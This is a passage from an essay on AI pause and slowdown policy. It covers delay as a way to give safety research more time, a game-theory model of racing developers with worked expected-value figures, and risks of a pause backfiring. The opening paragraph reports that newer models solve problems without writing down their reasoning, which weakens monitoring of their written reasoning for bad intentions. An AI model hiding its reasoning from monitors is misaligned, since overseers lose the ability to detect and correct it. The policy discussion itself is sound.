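Both teams learned this by doing the research, so extra time can at least show which methods work. But progress in AI can make a safety method less useful. Developers often look for bad intentions in a model's written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Fading of this kind would weaken Gan's policy. It also makes a pause more attractive in one respect, because a method that works on today's models stays useful for longer if nobody replaces those models.

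Delay can also help people find out how large the danger is. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes between making AI safer, judging its risk, and being able to restrain it. A year of research that made no system safer could still be valuable if it showed which systems nobody should launch, but only if governments or companies were able and willing to prevent those launches.

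### How much delay is on offer

People who want to slow AI down disagree about how much time is enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that "with the right choices" the risks can become very small, and that stopping or pausing is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI helping safety researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work and moderate caution will be enough. Lifland has not shown that many years would be enough either, and nobody has the measurement that would settle the question.

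Amodei proposes a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve later ones. Anthropic has promised to try waiting 14 days. Lifland estimates that the law would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, and that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period, would delay it by about four weeks.

Gan's standard productivity gives a rough estimate of what such delays might achieve. If safety research continued at its usual pace and all the delay came at the start, where it helps most in the standard case, four weeks would lower a 75% risk to about 72%, and 3.5 to 5 months would lower it to between 60% and 64%. This productivity has not been measured, but the figures suggest that the voluntary step is very small even on an optimistic view of safety research.

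Häggström compared Amodei's first plan to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the 14-day promise, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). The comparison assumes that stopping is safe, which opponents of a pause dispute.

### Why rational fear may not stop a race

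*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses game theory to argue that a company may not slow down by itself even if it thinks its product may kill everyone. In Tan's model, two players race to launch strong AI. The winner takes nearly everything, but a catastrophe hits both equally, whoever caused it.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that winning is worth 100, each player loses 1,000 in a catastrophe, and a launch has a 20% chance of causing one. A player who launches first can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120. A player who lets the rival launch first can expect −200, because the danger is the same and there is no prize. Launching first is better by 80. If each player would lose 10,000 instead, the results are −1,920 and −2,000, and launching first is still better by 80. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the difference because a player's expected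 loss from it is the same whoever launches first.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for situations in which players launch even though they expect to lose by doing so. A worse catastrophe makes this region larger because it adds launches that players expect to lose from, without giving anyone a reason to hold back. If Tan is right, a company may keep building even if its leaders are as frightened as the people who want a ban.

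The result depends on each player expecting the other to launch anyway. If the rival in the example would wait, launching still brings −120, but waiting brings 0. Tan contrasts the paper with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players decide whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first, so fear does help. Tan replies that the AI race is already under way and that each side now assumes the other is accelerating. The two models therefore differ mainly in whether rivals can still learn to trust one another, which inspections and treaties could influence.

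When a player has a safe lead, the severity of the catastrophe also affects the decision to wait again. If the leader in the example could wait three months, still launch first, and cut the risk from 20% to 10%, its expected result would improve from −120 to −10. A worse catastrophe would make waiting even more valuable. Tan's conclusion therefore applies better to players who are nearly tied than to a country that is a year ahead.

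Tan also predicts that "warning shots", disasters that fall short of extinction, will not slow the race. The attack on Hugging Face, a small test of this prediction, helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown, which several rivals welcomed. But it has changed the companies' statements more than their pace of development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

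Tan proposes two remedies. Governments could make developers liable for the harm they cause, including harm to their rivals, or developers could agree in advance that the winner will share the prize. In the example, if the winner gave the loser half the prize, both could expect the same result, so neither would gain by launching first. Liability has a weakness, because nobody could sue after human extinction. Tan answers that the faults that could cause extinction also cause smaller disasters, so a company that fears lawsuits over the smaller ones has a reason to prevent both.

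### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying benefits. Most involve one of four mechanisms: work moves to less careful developers, unused capacity builds up, warnings lose credibility, or the pause itself does damage.

A pause could push development abroad or underground, or into the armed forces if it exempts national security. Countries that sign a treaty might cheat, or accuse one another of cheating. The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could pause and then speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need longer than that to catch up because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. It adds that American companies cannot yet keep a determined government from stealing their models,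 so if the United States raced ahead, China might gain the same abilities almost at once.

These replies make a short American pause look less reckless, but they also imply limits on what it could achieve. A lead of about a year cannot provide the many years that the same group considers necessary, so advocates of a long pause depend largely on an international treaty, which does not exist. Lifland therefore wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and wants the government to seek an international agreement. Under his plan, if the talks failed, companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

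Chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause on training stronger models, so that progress becomes explosive once the pause ends. In Gan's model, some of this catching up helps. A 12-month pause at the very start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because developers then pass more quickly through the most dangerous levels of ability. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk. But Gan's model assumes that moving quickly to a stronger AI is no more dangerous than moving slowly, and people who worry about a sudden jump deny this. The AI Futures Project accepts that progress could be very fast and dangerous after a long international agreement ends. In an earlier plan, it proposed that the parties be able to destroy one another's computing power if the agreement collapsed.

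If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that they need. They may also stop listening to campaigners whose calls go unheeded if nothing terrible happens. Bad rules could produce paperwork instead of safety. Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about how much good an aggressive slowdown would do now, but all favour a moderate trial, which would give regulators experience and set a precedent. To discourage fake safety work, they would require companies to publish their safety research. A company that used its safety allowance to make its models more capable would then be sharing the results with its competitors. The group admits that companies might respond by keeping their most advanced methods out of safety research, which would make that research less useful.

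A pause could also become permanent, cause a recession, prolong the dangers of existing AI, or require so much surveillance that governments become more oppressive. The choice of rule affects some of these risks. The AI Futures Project notes that a government could misuse risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes, whereas a limit on computing power applies to every company equally and makes favouritism easier to spot. Amodei's plan relies on outside evaluators who work inside the companies, as supervisors do in some banks, which is far less intrusive than policing everyone who owns a computer. Such arrangements suit a slowdown among a few companies with enormous data centres. They would work less well for a pause lasting decades, since dangerous models might eventually run on ordinary consumer hardware, as Bostrom warns.
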